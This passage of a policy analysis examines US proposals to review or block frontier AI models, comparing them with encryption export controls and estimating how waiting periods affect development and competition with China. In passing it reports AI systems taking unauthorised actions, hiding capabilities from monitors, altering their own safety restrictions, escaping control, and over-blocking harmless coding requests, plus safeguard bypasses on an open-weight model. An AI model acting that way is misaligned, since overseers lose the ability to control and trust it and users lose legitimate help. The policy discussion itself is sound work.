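| Most ordinary software and devices | No wait, though some need an annual report |
| Encryption chips, programming toolkits and some forensic tools | 30-day review for customers outside the listed countries |
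| High-capacity network equipment and tools for breaking into networks | The same review, plus a licence for many government customers outside the listed countries |
| Code-breaking tools | The same review for private customers, and a licence for government customers |
| Products that let buyers insert their own encryption | No wait for the listed countries, and a licence elsewhere |

Exports to embargoed countries generally need a licence, whatever the product. A company also can't use the simplified procedure to export code-breaking or hacking tools if it has reason to know that the buyer will use them on a computer system without the owner's permission.

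The reforms quickly reduced licence applications for encryption products, which fell by 56% between fiscal years 1999 and 2000, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Office of Exporter Services*. In fiscal 2000, Commerce took an average of 15 days to decide applications on its own and 43 days when it consulted other agencies, as it did for 83% of them. Some of that difference must reflect harder cases. GAO's *Export Controls* gives a longer overall average of 50 days for Commerce, and 46 for the State Department. These times cover licences for goods of every kind, so they are only a rough guide to how long encryption reviews take.

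### Why the review became routine

Foreign competition and pressure from industry were the main reasons the old system ended. Programmers around the world were sharing encryption code over the internet, and export officials could do little to stop them. In 1999 a bill to loosen the controls passed all five House committees that had to consider it. The administration then announced similar changes itself, which let it keep the power to alter the rules later. Diffie and Landau add that Vice President Al Gore, who announced the changes, needed Silicon Valley's support for his presidential campaign. When the European Union removed controls on most encryption trade with its close partners in June 2000, the United States did the same within weeks.

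The American armed forces also had an interest in looser rules. They wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial products, and companies had little reason to make those products secure if they couldn't export the secure versions.

This explains why officials gave way, but not why the new review stayed quick. The change in default probably helped. Under the old system, a company could not sell a product abroad until an official approved it. After 2000, it could export the product after 30 days unless an official had found a reason to stop it or put the request on hold.

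Reviewers also had a narrower question to answer. Officials had tried for years to separate military from civilian encryption by its strength, which was hopeless because a bank transfer needs as much protection as a military secret. Under the new rules, reviewers mostly consider what a product does, how it is sold and who will buy it, which they can determine from a questionnaire. For example, equipment for private networks counts as high-capacity if it can encrypt at least 250 megabits a second.

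The NSA gave up much of its influence over ordinary products, but it still learns how the more sensitive ones work. The rules also remain strictest for equipment that protects large networks, whose traffic is especially valuable to an intelligence agency. This compromise probably made the agency less inclined to use the review to block other products.

### A 30-day look at an AI model

The June 2026 executive order also has a 30-day window and gives the NSA a central role, although Commerce is only consulted. But the work is much more open-ended. A company knows which encryption functions it put into a product, whereas developers and officials have to run experiments to find out how well a model can hack. The result depends on which tools they give the model and how long they let it work. Another 30 days of testing might always find something new, so officials would always have an argument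 for an extension.

Updates to AI models would also be harder to exempt, since further training can change a model's abilities, whereas a patch rarely changes a product's encryption. A rule that waived review for small updates would need a quick test to confirm that they were small.

The encryption review also causes less delay than the window for AI models, which can postpone a release to customers in the United States as well as abroad. The encryption review never postpones a launch in the United States, and companies can usually sell in the listed countries while they wait for permission to sell elsewhere.

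The default of treating silence as no objection would be easier to copy. A developer that takes part in the voluntary AI process may legally launch if officials haven't responded after 30 days, but since the directive against Anthropic it can't be sure that they would accept this. A published rule adopting the default would remove much of the doubt. The rule would be risky if reviewers were too busy to look at a dangerous model, but less so for a model on the developer's own computers than for exported software, which nobody can recall.

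Even a firm deadline would not cover informal talks like those companies held with the NSA in the 1990s. Officials could finish every AI review in 30 days and still delay launches by first negotiating whether a model is covered or which safeguards it needs.

Those negotiations could also weaken the product. A developer unsure what officials will accept might limit a model's security skills for every customer, including those who would use them to fix software. Anthropic's new safeguards for Fable 5 already block some harmless coding requests. The developer can easily loosen such safeguards later on its own computers, unlike a 40-bit key, but software people write in the meantime could keep flaws that a less restricted model would have found.

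## Proposed laws that would let the US government block a model

No federal law gives officials a specific power to stop a dangerous AI model, so in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against Claude Fable 5. Several proposals would create such a power but limit it, for example by requiring officials to give reasons, meet a deadline or persuade a judge.

### The main proposals

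In June, Anthropic (2026) published the Advanced AI Framework, a set of options for legislators. In an accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of an unsafe model. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Anthropic confirmed the draft and said it represented the June proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

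House members introduced two bills on 23 July. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, the Democrat who had objected to officials choosing OpenAI's customers, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It updates part of their June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The table compares the bills, using the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) for the first and the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) for the second.

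| Question | Anthropic's June framework | Anthropic's October draft | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Developers that use over 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Frontier developers | Developers that use over 10²⁶ calculations, with more duties for larger companies | Companies with at least $500 million in revenue from systems that cost over $100 million in computing to develop |
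| Who tests? | The developer and an independent evaluator | Evaluators that register with Commerce | Licensed verifiers, for the largest developers | Nobody before release |
| Who decides? | A government agency, or a court at its request | A federal court, at Commerce's request | The Commerce Secretary | The Homeland Security Secretary, through CISA |
| What justifies a block? | A missing or inadequate evaluation, or a significant catastrophic risk found by one | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of over 50 deaths or serious injuries | A present or impending risk of at least $1 billion in damage, or 50 deaths or serious injuries | An incident that has already happened |
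| What is the deadline? | An emergency order could lapse unless a court upholds it | Evaluators report an imminent risk within 72 hours, and the court then sets the pace | An order lasts 45 days at first, then 90 days, renewable | The order has no end date |
| Can the developer appeal? | Yes, in a fast court process | The developer can contest the case before any block | Yes, at a fast hearing and then in court | Yes, to the department within 48 hours and to a court within 60 days |
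| Does internal use count? | Yes, in risk reports | A court could block use as well as release | Yes, Commerce can suspend it | Apparently only if the company also offers the system to outsiders |

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further and proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the laboratories, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of development. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model internally to help build the next one. Amodei called the plan an early outline, though Anthropic has already taken some steps of its own, including a training delay reported by Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

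### How the proposals would affect launch dates

None of the four proposals in the table would require every new model to be approved before release, as new drugs must be. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to publish a report on a model's abilities and risks by launch day, but could launch without waiting for a response. The verifier would have access to the developer's records at any time, so it could do much of its work while engineers were finishing the model.

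Anthropic's June framework would mostly work the same way, since the evaluator would review a risk report that comes out at least every six months. But under one of its options, an agency could forbid further launches until a developer corrected a violation, such as giving its evaluator too little time. Such a ban could delay a finished model by weeks while the evaluator completes its work.

An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could cause a much longer delay. A provisional order followed by a final one could last up to 135 days without a fresh finding, 7.5 times as long as Fable was offline and almost twice the time between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The Commerce Secretary would have to lift the order earlier if the developer met its conditions or the danger passed. The order would have to state those conditions, whereas in June Anthropic didn't know at first what conditions it had to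 meet. The developer could ask for a fast hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, but Trahan's summary gives no timeframe for it.

Under the October draft, a model would stay available while Commerce made its case to a judge, so a slow court would prolong the public's exposure to a dangerous model rather than delay the developer. That exposure is tolerable if the model stays on the developer's own computers, but not if the developer could publish the weights before the court ruled.

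The Kill Switch Act covers models already in use. A company could ask the department to reconsider an order, and officials would have five days to reply, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If officials missed the deadline, the request would fail, so a busy department would have little reason to answer. The company could still go to court. Under the encryption rules, by contrast, a company may export its product if officials don't respond in time.

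### The threshold of $1 billion or 50 people

Under the October draft, the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The figures of $1 billion and 50 people match those in California's SB 53. California uses them to help define the risks that developers must assess and disclose, while the draft would use them to determine when the government could stop a model.

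The FRONTIER Act uses almost the same figures for its emergency orders, so the figures can't be the main reason critics prefer that bill. A figure of $1 billion is also not especially high for a cyberattack, since the White House estimated that the 2017 NotPetya attack caused about $10 billion in damage.

A high threshold for blocking models protects developers from arbitrary delays. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 models are dangerous. With a low threshold, officials might block 9 of the dangerous models and 99 of the safe ones. With a high threshold, they might block only 5 of each. The high threshold would spare 94 developers a needless delay but let through four additional dangerous models.

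The October draft would also have made the Fable shutdown harder to justify, because officials would have had to persuade a judge before customers lost access. They could have argued that a wider bypass of Fable's safeguards might lead to a billion-dollar attack.

The requirement that the risk be imminent is harder to defend. A criminal might need months to turn a model's advice into a biological weapon. A judge could therefore decide that the danger was not imminent on the day of release, even though blocking the release was the last chance to keep the model's weights from the criminal.

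A fixed standard of imminence also doesn't account for how much worse some disasters are than others. Suppose a 45-day suspension costs $500 million and would certainly prevent the harm. The suspension is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 50% for a disaster that does $1 billion in damage, or above 0.5% for one that does $100 billion. If judges took "imminent" to mean "probable", they would refuse many worthwhile suspensions for the larger disaster, where the power to suspend matters most.

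The draft's procedure would make it even harder for the government to block a model. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

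The Kill Switch Act sets a much lower threshold but applies only after something has gone wrong. Officials could act if a system's unintended conduct killed at least 10 people or caused $100 million in damage. They could also act without deaths or damage if a system hid a capability from its monitors or changed its own safety restrictions without permission. Such incidents could be common enough to let officials choose which companies to pursue, though each order would have to be proportionate.

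The FRONTIER Act comes closer to a sensible compromise. Commerce could suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary determination, but a longer suspension would require a written finding and therefore better evidence. Developers would also have to report some incidents that harmed nobody, such as unauthorised access to a model's weights. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the government would see many incidents under this bill but could act only on large ones.

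### State laws that require no approval

Three states already regulate frontier developers without making them wait for permission:

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Developers have 15 days to report a serious incident.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows only 72 hours for incident reports. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation.
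- Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits, which no other state law does, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Like other disclosure rules, these laws add little or no delay, and an annual audit doesn't have to happen at the time of a launch. They also do less to stop a dangerous release. A report can warn the public and give a prosecutor evidence, but officials may not read it until the model is in use.

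The FRONTIER Act would preempt, or override, state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic AI risks. Trahan's summary lists all three laws among those the bill would override. States could still protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. Preemption would spare developers from following several versions of the same rule, but it would also stop states from adopting stricter rules if the federal ones proved weak.

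Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, took a similar view of the Great American AI Act. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful overall because of its sweeping preemption. The FRONTIER Act ties preemption to the subjects it regulates, which seems to meet part of his objection. Hashim reports that Anthropic's October draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that this would probably make a court order against a model harder to get than it is now.

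### Keeping evaluators independent

The proposals rely heavily on private evaluators, so they could repeat the problem the FAA had with Boeing's engineers. Under the October draft, developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. That rule is too weak if the developer can also choose the evaluator, because a strict evaluator might not be hired again.

Evaluators could also certify themselves under the draft, and Commerce could never set standards for them. Bullock expects they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The FRONTIER Act would require evaluators to have a federal licence, and Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the evaluators were still independent of AI companies. But the act's central standard is vague. The evaluator would decide whether a developer had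 reduced a model's risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh it, and two honest evaluators could easily disagree.

Anthropic's June framework contains better safeguards than its October draft. It suggests that a common industry fund could pay evaluators, that officials could rate the evaluators' reasoning, and that highly rated evaluators could be assigned to developers at random. Evaluators would disclose their shareholdings and might have to wait before taking a job at a laboratory.

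Random assignment is probably the most useful of these ideas because an evaluator could no longer win business by being lenient. Its main drawback is delay, because a newly assigned evaluator would have to learn how a developer works, and few organisations are qualified to do the job. Congress could reduce the delay by assigning an evaluator for two or three years at a time instead of for each model.

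### Rules written with the laboratories' help

Leading laboratories have had unusual influence over these proposals. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reports that in September they were commenting on a Senate bill whose text was not public. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)* relays a Punchbowl report that the senators were close to proposing the bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Anthropic had objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek orders against models. The company also funds campaigns for AI regulation, and OpenAI's president funds opposing campaigns.

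Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, who has AI investments, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". In George Stigler's theory, established firms want rules that keep new competitors out. The direct costs of these proposals don't fit that theory well, because they fall mostly on the largest developers, including Anthropic. Under the FRONTIER Act, only a company with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain a verifier. The middle tier starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending. Smaller companies that train models above the compute threshold would mainly have to publish reports and disclose incidents, although Commerce could issue an emergency order against any of them.

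Compliance costs could still burden companies just above a threshold. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.04% for one that earns $50 billion. A rule can also favour established firms by making their existing practices compulsory. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the law would formalise what it and other large laboratories already did. Such a law costs those laboratories little, while a growing competitor may have to hire people to comply.

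Exempting small companies risks leaving dangerous models uncovered. Anthropic's June framework would not cover a developer with little revenue and less than $1 billion in annual research spending, even if its model were dangerous. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. If training needed less compute, more of the dangerous models could fall below the compute threshold, and Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. Anthropic has proposed reviewing each year who is covered and eventually using a threshold based on what models can do.

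The laboratories don't all want the same rules. In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic backed rival bills, and Anthropic's head of state government relations said transparency laws should not provide a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", according to Fortune (2026). In the Senate talks, Anthropic pushed for public disclosure of the risks from its own systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal for a federal law described preemption in much more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors that would have to replace state law.

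There is better evidence that Anthropic is trying to protect itself from the government than that it is trying to burden its rivals. Hashim attributes the October draft to a company that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted. He also quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic is more worried about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government can enforce them against everyone.

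Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that congressional offices had asked what the June framework would look like as a bill. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the draft left out some things the company wanted, partly because its newer ideas about pacing were not ready to become law. Cimino also said the preemption wording was "not precise enough", and Anthropic promised to revise it.

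Anthropic had good reason to want protection after the Fable shutdown, and its rivals would benefit from it too. Combining a weak blocking power with preemption of state law is harder to defend. In June, Anthropic said Congress should override state law only with a federal law at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework. The October draft seems to fall short of that because it would require an imminent risk, whereas one of the June options would let an agency act if it found that an evaluator was unqualified or had too little access.

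### Safeguards against political favouritism

In his June essay, Amodei asks for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". One measure in Anthropic's framework would make officials hold models of equal ability to the same standards. Another would let the agency block a model only for listed violations, not on its own assessment of a risk. This limit would make it harder to punish a company for a quarrel over a military contract, but it would also stop officials from blocking a model over a danger that the evaluator had missed.

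The FRONTIER Act relies more on openness and review. Congress would receive every order, and the Secretary would have to justify an order if the developer asked for a hearing. These checks would be better at exposing unfair orders than unfair leniency. If officials suspended one company's model and ignored a competitor's equally dangerous one, Congress would receive no order about the competitor.

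Federal officials could also get around the bill. It would be their only way to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but they might cite a different reason, such as the risk of foreign military use that Commerce cited in June. They could also ask a developer to delay a launch voluntarily, as they did with GPT-5.6. The developer might agree because it wants to avoid a 45-day order, and de facto licensing would then continue even though the law requires no licence. The October draft would make such requests less threatening, because Commerce would have to go to court to block a model and no other agency or official could suspend one.

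### Prospects in the new Congress

None of these proposals has become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists that bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that in August, Democratic Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the committee to consider the bill in September and add rules on containing models during tests. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that by 17 September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the full House. Anthropic's October draft was only ever a discussion text.

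Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both the House and the Senate in the next Congress, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Stanton expects them to push for AI legislation but thinks the White House may resist. Democrats will still need Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes to advance in the Senate and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

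The FRONTIER Act has the best chance of the proposals here because it already has sponsors from both parties. The Senate negotiations could produce another bipartisan bill, since they include Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Amodei's November plan looks less likely to pass soon. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

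Even if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act quickly, the system would take months to set up. Officials would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing evaluators, so if the bill became law on 1 April 2027, the rules would be due on 28 September. The first evaluators would then have to apply for licences. The new office would also need staff. The June discussion draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year, ten times its current budget, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, but Trahan's summary of the July bill mentions no such funding. Without that money, Commerce might have the power to suspend a model before it had enough experts to judge when to do so.

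## How waiting periods would affect development speed and competition

The wait of 60 to 90 days that Dario Amodei proposed in November could slow development itself, because it would keep a model from the researchers building its successor, whereas a review before release only delays access for customers.

### Later releases and slower development

Suppose a developer finishes a model every 180 days and would release each one immediately. If the government reviews every model for 30 days while the developer trains the next, the releases come on days 210, 390 and 570 instead of days 180, 360 and 540. Every release is 30 days late, but the delay doesn't accumulate because the releases are still 180 days apart.

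This assumes that the developer's staff can use the model during the review, which release rules allow. Development could still slow a little if engineers had to spend the month answering reviewers' questions, or if the developer needed customers' money or feedback to build the next model.

A wait on the critical path has a larger effect. If no useful research could happen during a 60-day wait, each 180-day generation would take 240 days. Four generations would take 960 days instead of 720, a third longer.

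The 960 days are an upper bound because the wait would rule out only one use of one model. Researchers could keep working with the previous model, collect data and run experiments. Let G be the normal length of a generation in days, W the wait, and r the speed of research during the wait as a fraction of its speed with the new model. Then

time for n generations = n × (G + (1 − r)W).

If research stops during each 60-day wait (r = 0), four generations take 960 days. If it continues at 80% of full speed (r = 0.8), researchers do 48 days' work during each wait, so they lose 12 days per generation and finish the fourth after 768 days. Only a much broader rule, such as a ban on all capabilities research during the wait, would bring the total close to 960 days.

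The same wait matters more when generations are short. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year ago. If a generation shrank to 90 days, a 60-day wait could lengthen it by up to two-thirds. However, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger training runs take longer to prepare, which would make a fixed wait a smaller part of each generation.

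Limiting computing power would slow development more than either kind of wait. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and finds that halving the growth rate of computing power would also halve the growth rate of that length. If the length now doubles every four months, it will grow 64-fold in two years. A single one-month delay would reduce this to about 54-fold, while halving the growth rate of computing power would reduce it to 8-fold. The finding assumes that AI can't set off runaway progress through better software alone.

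Some advocates of slower development want this stronger kind of limit. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes starting with a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including unreleased ones. The government could enforce the pause by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run existing models.

### Forecasts of the delay

Two forecasts published in early December 2026 estimate the effect of Amodei's proposal. Both use the AI Futures Project's computer model of how AI might speed up its own development.

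Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of wide ranges, and Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, a later milestone, by 37 days.

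The 126 days are more than twice as long as a single wait because the wait recurs with each new model. They are still far short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped slower development would provide. Gould and Bostock explain that research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one.

The two forecasts use the same model, so they don't confirm each other. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) adapted that model by assuming that AI is slower to learn which research results will be valuable in practice. With no waiting period, this assumption alone delays the forecast arrival of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 20 months, from June 2027 to February 2029. That is several times the delay caused by a 60-day wait. The forecasts are therefore better evidence that a wait has a modest effect than that it has an effect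 of exactly 126 days. They also don't estimate how likely Congress is to require a wait.

### Delays that developers chose

Developers have already imposed several delays on themselves.

| Decision in 2026 | What the developer postponed | Length | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, summer | Some higher-risk training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Claude had taken unauthorised actions |
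| OpenAI, September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinite | The model fell short in alignment tests |
| Anthropic, November | The initial training of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | Better security and alignment |
| Anthropic, November | The use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | 14 days after training | To limit the speed at which AI improves AI |

Around 1 September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some AI training over the summer. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it had also stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and most of the training had resumed by the time of the disclosure. Anthropic was the second leading laboratory to reveal such a pause, after OpenAI (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

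Reuters reported in September that OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a new Astra model than OpenAI had intended. The government's review of GPT-5.6 caused a shorter delay, pushing back that model's public launch by 13 days.

Anthropic's six-week delay applies to pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of building a model, although CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) calls it a delay to the model's release. Amodei described release delays separately. He said Anthropic had also held back some new models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of another model.

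*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company is moving over 100 employees to safety and security work and has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Anthropic said no particular incident had caused the delay. The delay may therefore do more for safety than its length suggests, but it will probably do little to slow research, because researchers can keep improving existing models while they wait to train a new one. Lifland estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks this is slightly too low.

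Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors don't seem to have minded. Other news could have moved the price, but the rise doesn't support the idea that any delay of a few weeks is ruinous.

A developer can also choose when its own delay starts and ends, but not when a government review does.

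Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for everyone. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Even over six generations of models, it would add at most 84 days in total.

A developer can sincerely want the law to require a long wait and still refuse, for commercial reasons, to adopt one alone. If two equal developers each build a model every 180 days and only one waits 60 days each time, that developer could be a generation behind after three models. If both wait, neither gains an advantage. The same reasoning applies to competition between countries.

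### The gap with Chinese models

China's best models are mostly open-weight, so comparisons between open-weight and closed models are a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a combined index and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure. The gap had been 64 days when its developer, Moonshot, published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out.

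The gap in hacking ability is larger. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind in October. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, had found a gap of four to seven months for slightly earlier models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

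The estimated gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may have prepared their models for the public questions, so the private tests are probably better evidence of general ability. Raschka's estimate of three months may therefore be too low.

The table shows how a one-off delay to American releases would change the gap between public models. It uses 93 days for general ability and 195 days for hacking. The last two columns assume that Chinese developers learn from American models after release, for example by training on their answers, and that each day of American delay therefore delays them by half a day.

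| American delay | General gap if China keeps its pace | Hacking gap if China keeps its pace | General gap if China is partly delayed too | Hacking gap if China is partly delayed too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 days | 195 days | 93 days | 195 days |
| 30 days | 63 days | 165 days | 78 days | 180 days |
| 90 days | 3 days | 105 days | 48 days | 150 days |

So a 30-day delay would leave American companies ahead in every case, but a 90-day delay could almost erase their lead in general ability. The figure of one half is only an illustration, because outsiders can't observe how much Chinese developers learn from American models.

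These figures describe what customers can buy. If American laboratories keep working during a review, their best unreleased models stay as far ahead as before. This unreleased lead matters more than the public gap if the worry is that China will be first to develop a decisive military or scientific capability. Lost sales could still reduce the money American companies have for research.

A wait on the critical path could also erode the laboratories' lead. If a 60-day wait delayed each generation by the full 60 days, a 93-day lead would disappear during the second generation. If it delayed each generation by 12 days, the lead would last almost eight generations.

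Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he thinks America's lead is large enough for reasonable precautions, and that the government has other ways to restrain China. The figures support this for a 30-day review. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than any American lead, and would therefore require an agreement with China.

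Chinese developers don't always release models as fast as they can either. Z.ai postponed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, citing safety. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given that reason, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

The gap also limits how long a restricted release can protect anyone. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that trusted partners used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 software flaws in the roughly five months before GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to everyone. Anthropic, which published the article, competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but CAISI also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for hacking. If a government review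 had kept Mythos Preview from those partners for 30 days, they would have lost about a fifth of their head start. Reviewing a model while defenders already have access to it would avoid this loss.

### Small firms and early access

A fixed waiting period costs a small developer more than a large one. Suppose a start-up has $60 million in cash, spends $5 million a month and has nothing on sale. A 30-day review would use up a twelfth of its cash, while an established developer could keep selling its previous model during the review.

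Few start-ups train frontier models, so these rules affect most of them as customers. A start-up that isn't on a list of trusted partners can now use a Chinese model while it waits. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 and scored 55 on one index, against 58 for Opus. For ordinary work, that option reduces the harm from waiting. It helps a security company less, because the gap in hacking ability is wider.

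Evidence from Europe suggests that general rules can favour large firms, at least for a while. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied how the EU's data-protection law affected more than 27,000 websites' use of outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies (*Privacy and Market Concentration*, Management Science, 2023). In the week after enforcement began in May 2018, the websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%. Most of the change faded by the end of that year, but it persisted in advertising, where regulators paid the most attention.

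The law had a harsher effect on mobile apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen and three colleagues, examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store and concluded that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones. Some of the lost apps may have had few users or poor privacy, so the number of apps alone doesn't measure the harm to consumers.

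The comparison with AI is loose, because the data-protection law applied to almost any firm that handled Europeans' personal data, whereas most proposed frontier rules exempt small developers. But the websites seem to have dropped small suppliers partly because using a well-known one felt safer. A bank choosing an AI supplier might likewise prefer a large developer whose models the government has already reviewed, even if a smaller developer's models are legal and equally good.

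### Open-weight developers

The August framework exempts open-weight models, which gives their developers an advantage whenever a review delays a closed competitor. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December by Raschka's measure. If reviews had delayed every closed model by 30 days, Ergo would have been 147 days behind.

Reviewing American open-weight models as well would remove this advantage but could help Chinese developers. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 84 days ahead of Ergo, and a 30-day review that postponed only Ergo would have extended that lead to 114 days. American customers could still have downloaded the Chinese model.

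A requirement for strong safeguards would be a more serious obstacle for open-weight developers than a wait. In tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. A closed developer that fails a safety review can add a classifier and try again, as Anthropic did with Fable. But no laboratory can enforce a safeguard once people have downloaded the weights, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out. The requirement could therefore amount to a permanent ban on a sufficiently dangerous open-weight model.

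Many companies oppose this outcome. The AI Daily Brief reports that in July nearly every major technology company signed an open letter urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI. Some have a commercial interest in free models, which they can build into products or run for customers. The security objection is still strong for models that are good at hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. A 30-day review would give defenders more time to prepare for such a model.
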